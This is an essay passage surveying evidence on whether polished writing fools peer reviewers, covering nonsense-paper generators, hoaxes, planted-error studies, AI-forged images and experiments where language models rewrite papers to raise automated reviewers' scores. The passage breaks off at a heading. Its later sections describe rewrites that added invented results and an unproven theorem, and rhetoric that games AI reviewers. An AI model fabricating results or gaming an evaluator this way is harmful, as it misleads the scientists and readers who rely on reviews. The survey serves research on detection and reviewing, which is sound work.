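The effect of irrelevant neuroscience text on readers' judgement has replicated better than the effect of brain images. Weisberg and colleagues introduced a test of the text effect in 2008. Participants read about a psychological finding, such as the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it, and rated an explanation of it from −3 to 3. Good explanations gave a reason, for example that people have trouble switching their point of view, while bad ones just restated the finding. Some good and some bad explanations also mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry, which did not help explain the finding.

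Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not among 48 neuroscience experts, who rated good explanations lower when they contained it. Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment five times with people recruited online. Combining those results with the original ones, they estimated that irrelevant neuroscience raised the rating of a bad explanation by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale.

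In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect depends on expertise. Their 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to 51 postdocs, lecturers and professors in neuroscience and related fields. Irrelevant neuroscience raised an explanation's ratings most among the least expert participants, and the advantage shrank as expertise rose. The most expert participants gave bad explanations lower ratings when the explanations included irrelevant neuroscience.

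Väth and colleagues also found only a small gap between ratings of good explanations, which averaged 0.89, and bad ones, which averaged 0.20 despite explaining nothing. They found no evidence that experts told the two apart better than other people did, and some experts gave an empty explanation two or three points out of three. However, in an earlier study they cite, by Hopkins and colleagues, experts averaged 1.53 for good explanations and −0.66 for bad ones. Expertise therefore seems to protect against irrelevant jargon, but it is less clear how much it helps people notice an empty explanation.

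A reader's field of expertise also matters. In Eriksson's experiment, the equation influenced people who had read more than 100 research reports at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100. A degree in a mathematical or scientific field apparently did help readers resist it, though Eriksson cautions that groups with different degrees may differ in more than their mathematical training.

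A referee is rarely an expert in everything a paper contains. Someone who knows image classifiers well may have to take a statistical argument or a piece of neuroscience on trust, which puts them in much the same position as Eriksson's sociologists.

### Explanations written by language models

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was correct, after reading the question and the model's explanation. The questions covered academic subjects and general trivia, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all old by now.

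In the main comparison, which had 179 participants, people trusted answers more when the explanation sounded confident and when it was longer. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

The longer explanations made participants more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability by the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

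People already preferred longer explanations before language models existed. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier research that found this preference, along with one for explanations that merely gave the phenomenon a label. However, Väth and colleagues cite several studies that ruled out length as the reason for the neuroscience results.

Steyvers and colleagues also found a way to make tone useful. A model's internal probabilities were a much better guide to whether its answer was right, with values between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure. They simulated a system that sounds sure only when those probabilities are high by selecting responses whose wording already matched them. People's confidence then matched the accuracy of the answers more closely. A confident tone misleads because it is usually unconnected to how likely the model is to be right.

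People can also be confidently wrong when they use models to check facts. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants judged whether claims were true, some with a model's explanation, some with retrieved evidence and some with both. On a confidence scale from 0 to 1, they averaged above 0.6 even when they were wrong. People who had no help were much less confident.

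Most of these participants had little else to judge by. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, participants usually adopted the model's answers to the academic questions. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A referee, however, can often check an explanation against what they already know.

### From the laboratory to a referee

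A referee's task differs greatly from the tasks in these experiments. Most participants were students or online workers who read a paragraph or two outside their own field and rated it. A referee reads a whole paper on a familiar subject, has to give reasons, and may change their mind after reading the other reviews. Participants also judged different things, including the truth of a statement, the intelligence of an author and the general quality of some research. Only the faculty in Armstrong's study came close to judging soundness, and they read only the conclusions.

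Eriksson's group with degrees in mathematics, science or technology is the most relevant to machine learning. The equation did not raise their average rating, but there were only 69 of them, and the spread of their ratings implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect of about −6 to 3 points, so a small benefit is still possible. It would be a mistake to apply the 4.7-point average for the whole sample to conference referees.

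The conditions of reviewing could weaken or strengthen these effects. Oppenheimer reports that people motivated to think a judgement through are more likely to discount irrelevant difficulty, while people short of time do so only when the cause of the difficulty is very obvious. Referees have more reason to be careful than students filling in a questionnaire for course credit, but they are also often short of time.

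## Nonsense papers, hoaxes and planted errors that human referees missed

Conferences and journals have published meaningless papers. Most of these cases are weak evidence that polish misleads referees, because there is little sign that a referee read the paper. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted errors in a manuscript and counted how many the referees reported.

### How SCIgen writes a paper

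Three MIT students wrote the nonsense generator SCIgen in 2005. According to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*, it took them a week or two and grew out of an earlier program for generating high-school essays. Both programs use a context-free grammar, which is a list of rules for replacing a blank with words, further blanks or both. Here is a tiny invented example, with the blanks in capitals:

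- SENTENCE becomes "We prove that THING are PROPERTY" or "Although many PEOPLE doubt that THING are PROPERTY, we prove that THING are PROPERTY".
- PEOPLE becomes "engineers" or "physicists".
- THING becomes "caches", "compilers" or "PROPERTY networks".
- PROPERTY becomes "scalable", "stochastic" or "optimal".

The program starts with SENTENCE and picks one of the two patterns at random. Suppose it picks the longer one and fills the first three blanks with "engineers", "caches" and "optimal". For the next THING it picks "PROPERTY networks", which contains another blank, and fills that with "stochastic". It then fills the last blank with "scalable", which produces "Although many engineers doubt that caches are optimal, we prove that stochastic networks are scalable."

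These four rules can produce 465 different sentences, all grammatical. None of the rules concerns whether a sentence is true or follows from the one before.

SCIgen does the same with a far larger grammar, which its creators wrote by hand. In *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, Labbé, Labbé and Portet write that its papers have an abstract, an introduction, related work, a model, an evaluation and a bibliography, and always include formulae, graphs and tables. They point out that the text looks natural because much of it consists of phrases a person wrote.

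Labbé and colleagues compare this method with an older one, the Markov chain, which picks each word according to what usually follows the previous few words in a collection of real text. A Markov chain trained on presidential speeches uses a president's vocabulary but often breaks the rules of grammar. People notice the errors immediately, but the generated text is hard for software that counts words to detect. Such software easily catches SCIgen's papers, which can get past an inattentive person. Language models write grammatically and with a natural vocabulary, so neither their grammar nor their word choice gives them away.

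The students submitted two SCIgen papers to the 2005 World Multiconference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics, which they suspected of having very low standards. According to the project's own page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, the organisers accepted one and rejected the other. The accepted paper, "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy", is the best-known success of machine-written nonsense, but the conference accepted it as a non-reviewed paper.

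### Detection and removal

Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, found that he could identify SCIgen papers by comparing word counts. For two texts *A* and *B* of equal length, the distance between them is

distance = Σ |*F*ᵢA − *F*ᵢB| / (*N*A + *N*B)

where *F*ᵢA is the number of times word *i* appears in *A*, and *N*A is the total number of words in *A*. If the texts differ in length, the method first scales down the counts of the longer one. Two texts with identical word counts have a distance of 0, and two with no words in common have a distance of 1. For example, if two ten-word texts share four words and differ in the other six, the differences add up to 12, and the distance is 12/20, or 0.6.

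Software then groups the texts that are closest together. In a test with 12 SCIgen papers and 12 real computer science papers, the average distance between the two kinds was 0.62, and the software separated them cleanly. SCIgen's papers resembled the work of a single author who always writes about the same subject. They also used fewer different words, with 1,539 in a typical stretch of 10,000, compared with 2,178 in the real papers.

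Labbé used the method to search published conference proceedings and found SCIgen papers in more than 30 of them from 2008 to 2013, according to Nature's *Publishers withdraw more than 120 gibberish papers* (2014). Springer had published 16 of the papers, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, had published more than 100. In one, the authors promised to disprove "that spreadsheets can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact". Both publishers began removing the papers.

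It is unclear who reviewed these papers, if anyone did. Springer said its proceedings had been peer reviewed. IEEE would not say whether the conferences were supposed to review submissions. Richard Van Noorden, who wrote the Nature article, told a reader he did not know what kind of review the papers had received, and added that reviewers of conference papers do not always write reports. The motive is also unclear. One named author said he had not known about the paper until the conference organisers contacted his university.

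*Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (Cabanac and Labbé, 2021) reports a later, wider search that found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. Publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34, but were still distributing the other 197, sometimes for a fee. Some of the papers contained genuine references, apparently added to raise the citation counts of real work, which works even if nobody believes the paper, as long as it is published.

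SCIgen papers are nevertheless very rare. Cabanac and Labbé estimated 75 per million papers in information and computing sciences. Nobody knows how many SCIgen papers conferences rejected, so this estimate doesn't give the chance that a nonsense paper passes review.

Eldredge wrote Mathgen, which uses parts of SCIgen's code to generate mathematics papers. Retraction Watch reported that IOP Publishing retracted five computer-generated papers published between 2018 and 2020, attributing some to SCIgen and others to Mathgen. All five appeared in a conference series on earth and environmental science, though two had mathematical titles, one of them "Newton Categories for a Solvable Element". An editor could have seen from the title alone that such a paper did not belong there, so good prose probably had nothing to do with its acceptance.

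Local organisers run many of these conferences, and the publisher may know little about how they review papers. 李 (2026), in *数百条通过广告购买的论文最终刊发*, a Chinese news report, describes a study by Anna Abalkina and colleagues of advertisements selling authorship of papers. Of 4,407 advertised titles, 2,062 matched papers that later appeared in IEEE conference proceedings. IEEE has the right to check how organisers review papers but usually does so only after a problem arises. The advertised papers are a small share of the about 300,000 conference papers IEEE publishes each year, but they made up more than a fifth of the papers at three conferences.

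### Three hoaxes written by people

In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published *Transgressing the Boundaries* in the cultural studies journal Social Text, then revealed that it was a parody. He had filled it with admiring quotations from theorists the editors respected and meaningless claims about physics and mathematics. He wanted to know whether the journal would publish nonsense that sounded good and flattered its editors' views.

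Sokal submitted one hoax paper to one journal, Social Text, which accepted it. The journal did not use outside referees at the time, so the hoax cannot support a conclusion about referees. The editors read the paper and later said they had found it rather odd and had asked for cuts, which Sokal refused to make. They published it partly because it was unusual for a physicist to write for them. The paper's learned tone, the editors' own politics or Sokal's profession may have swayed them.

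*Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013) describes a much larger test that the journalist John Bohannon ran for the magazine *Science*. He submitted versions of a flawed paper to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors a fee. The paper reported that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. A program filled in a different molecule, lichen and type of cancer cell for each journal, much as SCIgen fills in its blanks.

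Unlike SCIgen's output, Bohannon's paper made sense, but it had scientific faults. The text claimed that larger doses had a larger effect, but the graph showed no such trend. The treated cells had also been exposed to a lot of alcohol, which kills cells, while the untreated comparison cells had not. Bohannon considered these faults serious enough for any competent referee to reject the paper.

Of the 304 journals, 157 accepted the paper and 98 rejected it, so 62% of those that reached a decision accepted it. The other 49 were defunct or had not decided by the time he wrote. About 60% of the decisions, acceptances and rejections together, came without any sign of peer review. An editor can reasonably reject a bad paper without sending it to referees, but an acceptance without review probably means that nobody read the paper. Only 36 journals sent back comments that identified any of the scientific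 problems, and 16 of those accepted the paper anyway.

The usual objection is that Bohannon had no control group. He did not submit the paper to subscription journals, so he could not show that open-access journals were worse. He also deliberately included many journals from a list of suspected predatory publishers, which take authors' fees but do little or no reviewing. Of the listed journals that reached a decision, 82% accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those from a more respectable directory. The overall acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of journals he chose.

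Bohannon worried that perfect English would look suspicious, since his invented authors worked at invented African institutions. He therefore used Google Translate to put the paper into French and back, then corrected the worst mistakes. The result was grammatical but read as if a non-native speaker had written it. At least 157 journals accepted the paper even though its prose was not especially good.

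In 2017 and 2018, Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian submitted 20 hoax papers to journals in gender studies and related fields. They believed that these fields would publish poor or absurd work if it reached fashionable conclusions. They had to reveal the project in October 2018 because journalists were asking questions. By then, journals had accepted seven of the papers and published four of them. Another seven were still in the review process, and the hoaxers had given up on the other six.

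Referees did read these papers, and many wrote detailed reports, which makes the project more informative about refereeing than Sokal's hoax. The best-known paper, in the journal Gender, Place & Culture, claimed to draw on many hours of watching dogs and their owners in the parks of Portland, Oregon, but nobody had made these observations. Referees in any field have to trust that authors collected their data, and a referee who believed the observations were real was not necessarily foolish to find them worth publishing. Partly for this reason, some journals now interview authors about their work.

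The hoaxers did not submit comparable papers in other fields, or papers with equally bad arguments and unfashionable conclusions, so the project cannot show that the fields' politics explain the acceptances. It's also unclear how bad the accepted papers were. The early submissions were crude and did poorly. The hoaxers then read more of the literature, followed the referees' advice and had more success. Their arguments and engagement with earlier work improved along with their style, so the later success can't be credited to polish alone.

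### Hoaxes and frauds written with language models

Language models have made hoaxes much quicker to write. In October 2025 Pascual Diago, who researches mathematics teaching at the University of Valencia, answered an unsolicited invitation from the Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology. As he recounts in Retraction Watch's *Forget pickles and ice cream*, he had ChatGPT write a paper about the effect of mathematics teaching on childbirth. The paper reported that pregnant mathematicians developed "mild cravings for prime numbers" and cited authors with names like Sneakydez and Cheatillo.

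Nine days after Diago submitted the full paper, the journal told him it was acceptable with minor changes. The review praised it as "fairly written and interesting" and asked him to cite several unrelated papers. He highlighted some passages at random, added the requested citations and some invented ones, and sent the paper back five minutes later with nothing else changed. The journal accepted it within an hour, billed him $2,949 and published it even though he never paid.

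Diago tested one journal, which he already regarded as predatory, and made the paper as ridiculous as he could. A reader would have seen within a few lines that it was a joke, so the praise in the review doesn't show that the prose impressed anyone. ChatGPT saved Diago some effort, but SCIgen would probably have worked just as well.

*記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how IEEE Spectrum reporter Benjamin Skuse tried a more respectable journal, IEEE Access. He gave it two machine-written optics papers with the agreement of its managing editor, Jenny Mahoney. One of them, written with free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, described a study that nobody had done. One checking tool flagged 12 of its references as fabricated, and another could not verify 24. A physicist who works on the subject thought the paper looked professional, but he doubted some of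 the physics and complained that the abstract had too many abbreviations.

An automated research system called FARS wrote the other paper after running real computational experiments. Skuse put his own name on it and deleted the notice that a machine had written it. The tools found no fabricated references. Mahoney said the journal would still have rejected the paper for relying too heavily on preprints. She also noticed meaningless labels and other oddities in the figures, which the tools had missed.

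Neither paper reached referees, so the test doesn't show how referees would have responded. Mahoney also knew both papers were part of a test and may have looked harder than usual. Still, checking references caught the paper about an imaginary study, though it helped little with the one whose experiments had been run.

A real fraud nearly deceived a journal editor who was not expecting one. Koyama (2026), in *The New Age of Academic Fraud*, describes a submission to Explorations in Economic History on whether industrialisation increased support for the radical left in the Ottoman elections of 1918. There were no such elections, but the paper had a sensible question and a recognisable statistical method, and he was about to send it to referees when he wondered whether the Ottoman Empire had held elections that year.

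Koyama asked Anthropic's model Claude to look at the paper, and Claude pointed out that the statistical regressions meant to isolate the effect of industry adjusted for each district's distance from Petrograd and Moscow. The author had copied the results of a genuine study of the 1917 Russian election and presented them as results from another country. The wording was different enough that an ordinary plagiarism check might have missed the copying.

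This is probably the best example of polish making a paper more convincing, because an experienced editor read it and initially found it plausible. It is only one case, though, and he did catch it, by checking a historical fact rather than by noticing that the prose sounded machine-written. Specialists in Ottoman history would very likely have noticed the same error, but they might have struggled if the author had invented results for an election that did take place.

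False information can also enter the literature through the reference list. Futurism reports that a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin disease called bixonimania and posted two fake studies of it online in 2024. They wanted to see whether chatbots would treat the disease as real, and several did. Peer-reviewed papers later cited the fake studies. The referees of those papers either did not look up the citations or did not realise that the disease was imaginary.

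These cases do not show how common the problem is. Sokolov found in *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026* that 23.6% of all retractions in 2025 carried a label for computer-aided or computer-generated content. But the label covers more than nonsense and fabrication, and a count of retractions leaves out papers that nobody has caught.

### Errors planted on purpose

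Hoaxers usually learn only whether a journal accepted their paper. Researchers who plant errors in a manuscript can count how many each referee reports, and by sending the same manuscript to hundreds of referees, they can measure how well referees catch errors in general. The main experiments took place at medical journals, whose editors had access to referees and wanted to know how well refereeing worked.

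Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the British Medical Journal (BMJ) had already accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's referees. They reported the results in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998). The 221 referees who replied mentioned an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking referees to sign their reports made a significant difference to that number. One group of referees did not know they were taking part in a study.

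The same year, *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* by William Baxt and colleagues reported a test using an invented manuscript. The manuscript described a trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine, and it contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. Baxt's team sent it to all 262 referees of the Annals of Emergency Medicine. Of the 203 who reviewed it, 68% did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

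In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (2008), Sara Schroter and colleagues tested whether training helps referees find errors. They randomly assigned 607 BMJ referees to a face-to-face course, a self-taught course or no training. Each referee received three papers in turn, each containing nine major and five minor errors. Training had only a small effect.

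| Study | Referees | Major errors planted | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 who replied | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| Baxt and colleagues | 199 who made a recommendation | 10 | about 3.4 (34%) |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 recruited | 9 in each of three papers | 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 (29% to 33%) |

Across these results, a referee consistently reports between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. Referees may notice somewhat more than they report, because someone who has found a fatal flaw in how a trial assigned its patients has little reason to list eight more errors.

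Referees also don't need to find every error to reject a paper. In Baxt and colleagues' study, 199 referees made a recommendation: 117 favoured rejection, 67 revision and 15 (8%) acceptance. Those who recommended rejection had found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for those who recommended acceptance. A referee who misses most of the errors in a very bad paper may therefore still make the right recommendation. The risk of a wrong recommendation is greater when a paper has a single serious error and is otherwise sound.

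Having several referees helps with such a paper, but less than one might hope. If each has a 25% chance of finding the error, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of three finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.25)³ = 1 − 0.42 = 0.58

or 58%. It would take about eight referees to reach 90%.

In practice, referees share blind spots. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each referee has a 50% chance of finding any given error in one half of all serious errors, and that no referee ever finds those in the other half. A single referee then finds 25% of serious errors on average. Three referees together find 0.5 × (1 − 0.5³), or 44%, and adding more referees can't raise the figure above 50%.

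Some errors are easier to find than others. In Schroter and colleagues' study, referees most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, about twice the average rate for major errors. If the errors vary this much, 58% is too optimistic an estimate of the chance that at least one of three referees, with an average detection rate of 25%, will find a given error. For the same reason, a journal would gain more from adding a referee with different expertise, such as a statistician, than from adding another specialist in the same subject.

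None of these experiments varied the quality of the writing, so they don't measure how much polish matters. They do provide a baseline by showing that referees missed most serious errors in ordinary papers long before language models could write papers. Researchers have since run similar tests on automated reviewers.

### Forged images

Someone who knows what to look for can see a planted error in a manuscript, but may not be able to see that an image is forged. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested whether researchers could recognise forgeries of two common kinds of image: western blots, in which dark bands indicate how much of a protein a sample contains, and photographs of tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals.

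The team took 52 real images from 16 published studies and made a forged version of each with OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0. They told the model in plain language what to change, for example to keep the background and reverse the trend in the protein. A successful forgery usually took five to ten attempts. Each one kept the look of the original but changed the experiment's apparent result.

They then asked 24 researchers to tell the real images from the forged ones. All had doctorates, more than five years' experience and a record of reviewing manuscripts. Their average accuracy was 50.5%, about chance. The reviewers flagged 38.5% of the forged images as fake and the same share of the real ones, so an image they flagged was no more likely to be forged than one they didn't.

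Commercial detectors did somewhat better. The best of the three scored a randomly chosen forgery as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real image 79% of the time, while the worst was no better than guessing. Luo and colleagues consider none of them reliable enough for a journal to use alone, since a false alarm can start an investigation of an innocent author.

The test was harder than ordinary reviewing in some ways. The team discarded failed forgeries, so the results apply only to a forger willing to keep trying, though needing five to ten attempts would deter few forgers. The reviewers also judged images alone, not whole papers, in which a forged blot might contradict a number in the text. But they were looking for forgeries, while a referee normally assumes that images are genuine. The sample was small and covered only two kinds of image, but a study of microscopy found a similar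 result. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* cites a survey of 250 scientists in which experts distinguished real microscope images from generated ones with 40% to 51% accuracy.

Unlike a test of polish, which would vary appearance, the study by Luo and colleagues kept the appearance of each image almost constant and changed what it showed. Their result means that, for these images, a professional appearance no longer gives a referee any information about whether the experiment came out as claimed. Better training for referees is unlikely to solve this, and Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the original, uncropped images.

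### Telling polish apart from neglect

Several of the most embarrassing acceptances show neglect. Nobody refereed the "Rooter" paper, and it is very unlikely that anyone read Diago's paper or the mathematics in IOP's environmental series. Most of the papers in Bohannon's test that were accepted probably went unread too. Good writing cannot have persuaded referees who never read it, so worse writing would probably not have stopped these papers. Such venues need to ensure that somebody reads the submissions.

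People did read Sokal's paper, the later papers by Pluckrose and colleagues, and the manuscripts with planted errors. Polish may have contributed to their oversights, but so may politics, trust in the authors' data, haste or a lack of statistical training. These studies cannot separate the explanations because none compared a polished and a rough version of the same paper.

A journal could test whether polish hides errors by planting eight errors in a paper and sending each referee either a fluent or a clumsy version at random. Suppose referees find an average of 2 errors in the clumsy version and 1.7 in the fluent one. If they find each error independently of the others, an experiment with about 250 completed reviews of each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more reviews if referees vary a lot in skill. Schroter and colleagues recruited 607 referees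 for their study of training, so a large journal could run an experiment of roughly this size.

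## How automated reviewers respond to style

Asking hundreds of referees to review two versions of a paper is expensive. Automated reviewers can do it for very little money, so researchers have run several such experiments with them. Rewriting a paper can change its score, but the size of the change depends a lot on the reviewing model and on what the rewrite changes.

### Sixty rewritten papers

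Baumann and colleagues picked 60 ICLR 2026 papers at random and had language models rewrite them without running any new experiments. Automated reviewers scored the original and rewritten versions from 1 to 10. The team tested every combination of four sets of rewriting instructions, two rewriting models (OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewing models (the same two and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5), for a total of 24 conditions.

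Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points, a statistically significant increase in nearly every condition. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits earlier evidence that models favour text like their own. But Claude also raised more scores than it lowered, so a preference for a model's own style cannot fully explain the rise.

Baumann and colleagues found that, on average, the rewriting added 52 hedging words such as "may" and "suggests" to each paper and removed 29. It also added 34 emphasis words such as "strong" and "robust" and removed 23. The team reports these as increases of 78% and 45%, but the percentages compare the words added with the words removed, not the rewritten papers with the originals. The net change was only a few dozen words per paper.

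The team also read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, such as more confident-sounding abstracts and introductions that claimed more contributions. But one paper had gained a section with invented accuracy figures, and another a theorem with no proof.

Those additions bear on whether the papers' claims are true, so they are not polish. They made the papers worse, but a reviewer who believed the invented figures would have had a reason to raise the score.

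The rewriting model had also received the first automated review and instructions to raise the score, so it could address that reviewer's complaints. An author who polishes a paper before submitting it has no such review. The 0.45 points therefore measure how much a model can gain by editing a paper in response to a review, and nobody knows how much of that gain came from polish.

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler check. They had a model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving content such as the reported results. With 40% of the text polished, an automated reviewer's average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This increase is probably closer to the effect of polish alone, though the two studies used different papers and reviewing systems.

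### Does a clearer paper deserve a higher score?

One could object that this is not a flaw, because clearer papers are better. Conferences ask reviewers to rate presentation, so if rewriting makes a method easier to follow, a somewhat higher overall score is fair.

Baumann and colleagues agree that language models can help authors with readability and grammar, but say the rewriting in their experiment was different because no person checked it and it targeted the automated reviewer's preferences. An author who submitted a paper rewritten this way would be responsible for any invented claims in it. They also found that rewriting made the papers' abstracts and introductions 6.5% more similar to one another. Widespread use, they argue, would therefore push scientific writing towards a single style.

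The reply is convincing about invented claims but less so about clarity, because papers can become both more alike and easier to read. Human experts could have compared the two versions blind, but the study did not include such a test.

Li and colleagues had a model revise papers in response to automated reviews, then looked at 230 criticisms that no longer appeared when the automated reviewer read the revised versions. Of these, 56 called for something rewriting could not supply, such as a new comparison. Human annotators judged that the revisions had addressed 81 of the other 174. Some of the revisions were real improvements, but the remaining 149 criticisms disappeared without being addressed. Chance explains part of this, because a second review of an unchanged paper would also raise different points.

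Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that reworded abstracts raised automated reviewers' scores for soundness as well as presentation. The higher soundness scores are harder to defend, since rewording an abstract does not change the underlying research.

### Confident and cautious wording

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, controlled the content more strictly. They took 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half accepted and half rejected, and had a model rewrite each one to sound either confident or cautious. They gave the model rules about what to leave unchanged and used software to compare the rewrites with the originals. Six models then reviewed every version.

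| Reviewing model | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Same score | Average scores (confident, cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 72% | 3.6, 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 54% | 4.6, 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 37% | 4.7, 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 39% | 7.2, 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 55% | 8.0, 7.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 26% | 6.1, 5.3 |

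All six models favoured the confident versions, but by very different amounts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer, 21% of papers passed the acceptance threshold only in their confident version, and 2.8% only in their cautious one. Some of the smaller differences are hard to notice in a single paper because scores vary between repeated reviews. When GPT-5.5 reviewed an unchanged paper ten times, its scores typically varied by about half a point.

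The cautious versions scored lower than the original papers with all six reviewers, while the confident versions scored significantly higher with only two. The rewriting had also changed the cautious versions much more. They contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. An author who writes in the usual way would therefore gain little by sounding more certain, but one who hedges heavily could lose points.

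Heavy hedging did not change the evidence in the paper, so a reviewer who judged that evidence directly would have had little reason to change the score. Lower scores for caution also give authors a reason to hide their doubts. Still, a lower score is not obviously a mistake, because "the results suggest" is a weaker claim than "the results show", and a reader could reasonably take nine times the usual number of hedges as a sign that the authors doubt their evidence.

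These results make Baumann and colleagues' word counts harder to interpret. Their rewriting added more hedges than it removed, yet scores rose. The hedges are therefore unlikely to explain the rise. Something else in the rewriting, perhaps the responses to criticism or the invented material, must have outweighed them.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also rewrote the papers in grammatical English typical of either native or non-native speakers. None of the six reviewers significantly favoured either version. The rewriting was strong enough to matter, because three of the models did favour the native versions when told to give weight to style. Automated reviewers may therefore treat authors writing in a second language more fairly than human referees do. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary experimental evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native.

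*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* describes an experiment with 4,200 versions of 120 ICLR 2026 submissions. The effect of rhetoric on automated reviewers depended on the reviewing model, the range of scores and how strict the evaluation was.

Few studies compare automated and human reviewers directly. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites one that covered over 99,000 articles from the Research Excellence Framework, Britain's national assessment of university research. In many fields, the complexity of an abstract's language was more strongly associated with ChatGPT's score than with a proxy for the experts' score. But the proxy was based on the scores of whole departments, so it would be only weakly related to any one article's wording even if the experts cared a great deal about wording.

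### Do automated reviewers favour papers written by models?

If automated reviewers respond to style, they might prefer papers written in the style of a language model. The main experiment in *LLM-REVal* tested this with 100 human-written ICLR papers on ten topics, each paired with a paper that an automated system wrote from the same keywords. Three models reviewed both sets, and all three gave the machine-written papers higher average scores, by 0.14 to 0.33 points out of 10. GPT-5.5, for example, scored the machine-written paper higher in 47 pairs and the human-written one higher in 19.

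Li and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that the machine-written papers were simply better. They used the same keywords to keep the topics similar. The system predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments, so the researchers capped each predicted improvement at the improvement in the matching human paper. They also asked 13 people with graduate training in computer science to compare 15 of the pairs without knowing who had written which paper. These annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgements and the machine-written one in 33.3%.

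The human comparison is weak evidence. Two people judged each pair, so the percentages come from only 30 judgements: 17 for the human papers, 10 for the machine-written ones and 3 ties. If the annotators had no preference, a split at least that uneven would happen about a quarter of the time. The researchers also chose the pairs in which the automated scores most favoured the machine-written paper. The automated reviewer was most likely to have overrated the machine-written paper by chance in those pairs, so people would tend to disagree with the reviewer even if it had no general bias.

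The acceptance rates are more worrying than the difference in scores. The machine-written papers reported results from experiments nobody had run, but with the acceptance threshold at 6, the three reviewers accepted 56%, 71% and 71% of these papers. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that fabricated papers often passed automated review even when a reviewer had flagged them as suspicious.

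Evidence from real conferences gives less support for favouritism. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, using a word-frequency detector to identify model-assisted text. At ICLR, model-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

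When Sharma and colleagues compared model-assisted and other reviews of the same paper, they found no statistically significant favouritism by model-assisted reviews towards model-assisted papers. The apparent favouritism fell from about 0.38 points to about 0.10 in that comparison. Model-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and model-assisted papers were more common among them, making up 6.2% of the lowest-rated papers and 2.2% of the highest-rated.

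People who had used a model for help wrote most of these reviews. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o, now an old model, write whole reviews alone, it gave almost every paper a score between 6 and 7, whatever the paper's quality. If every paper gets nearly the same score, the weakest papers gain the most, as does any group that contains many of them, even if the model doesn't favor machine-written text.

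### Inflated scores and the prediction of acceptance

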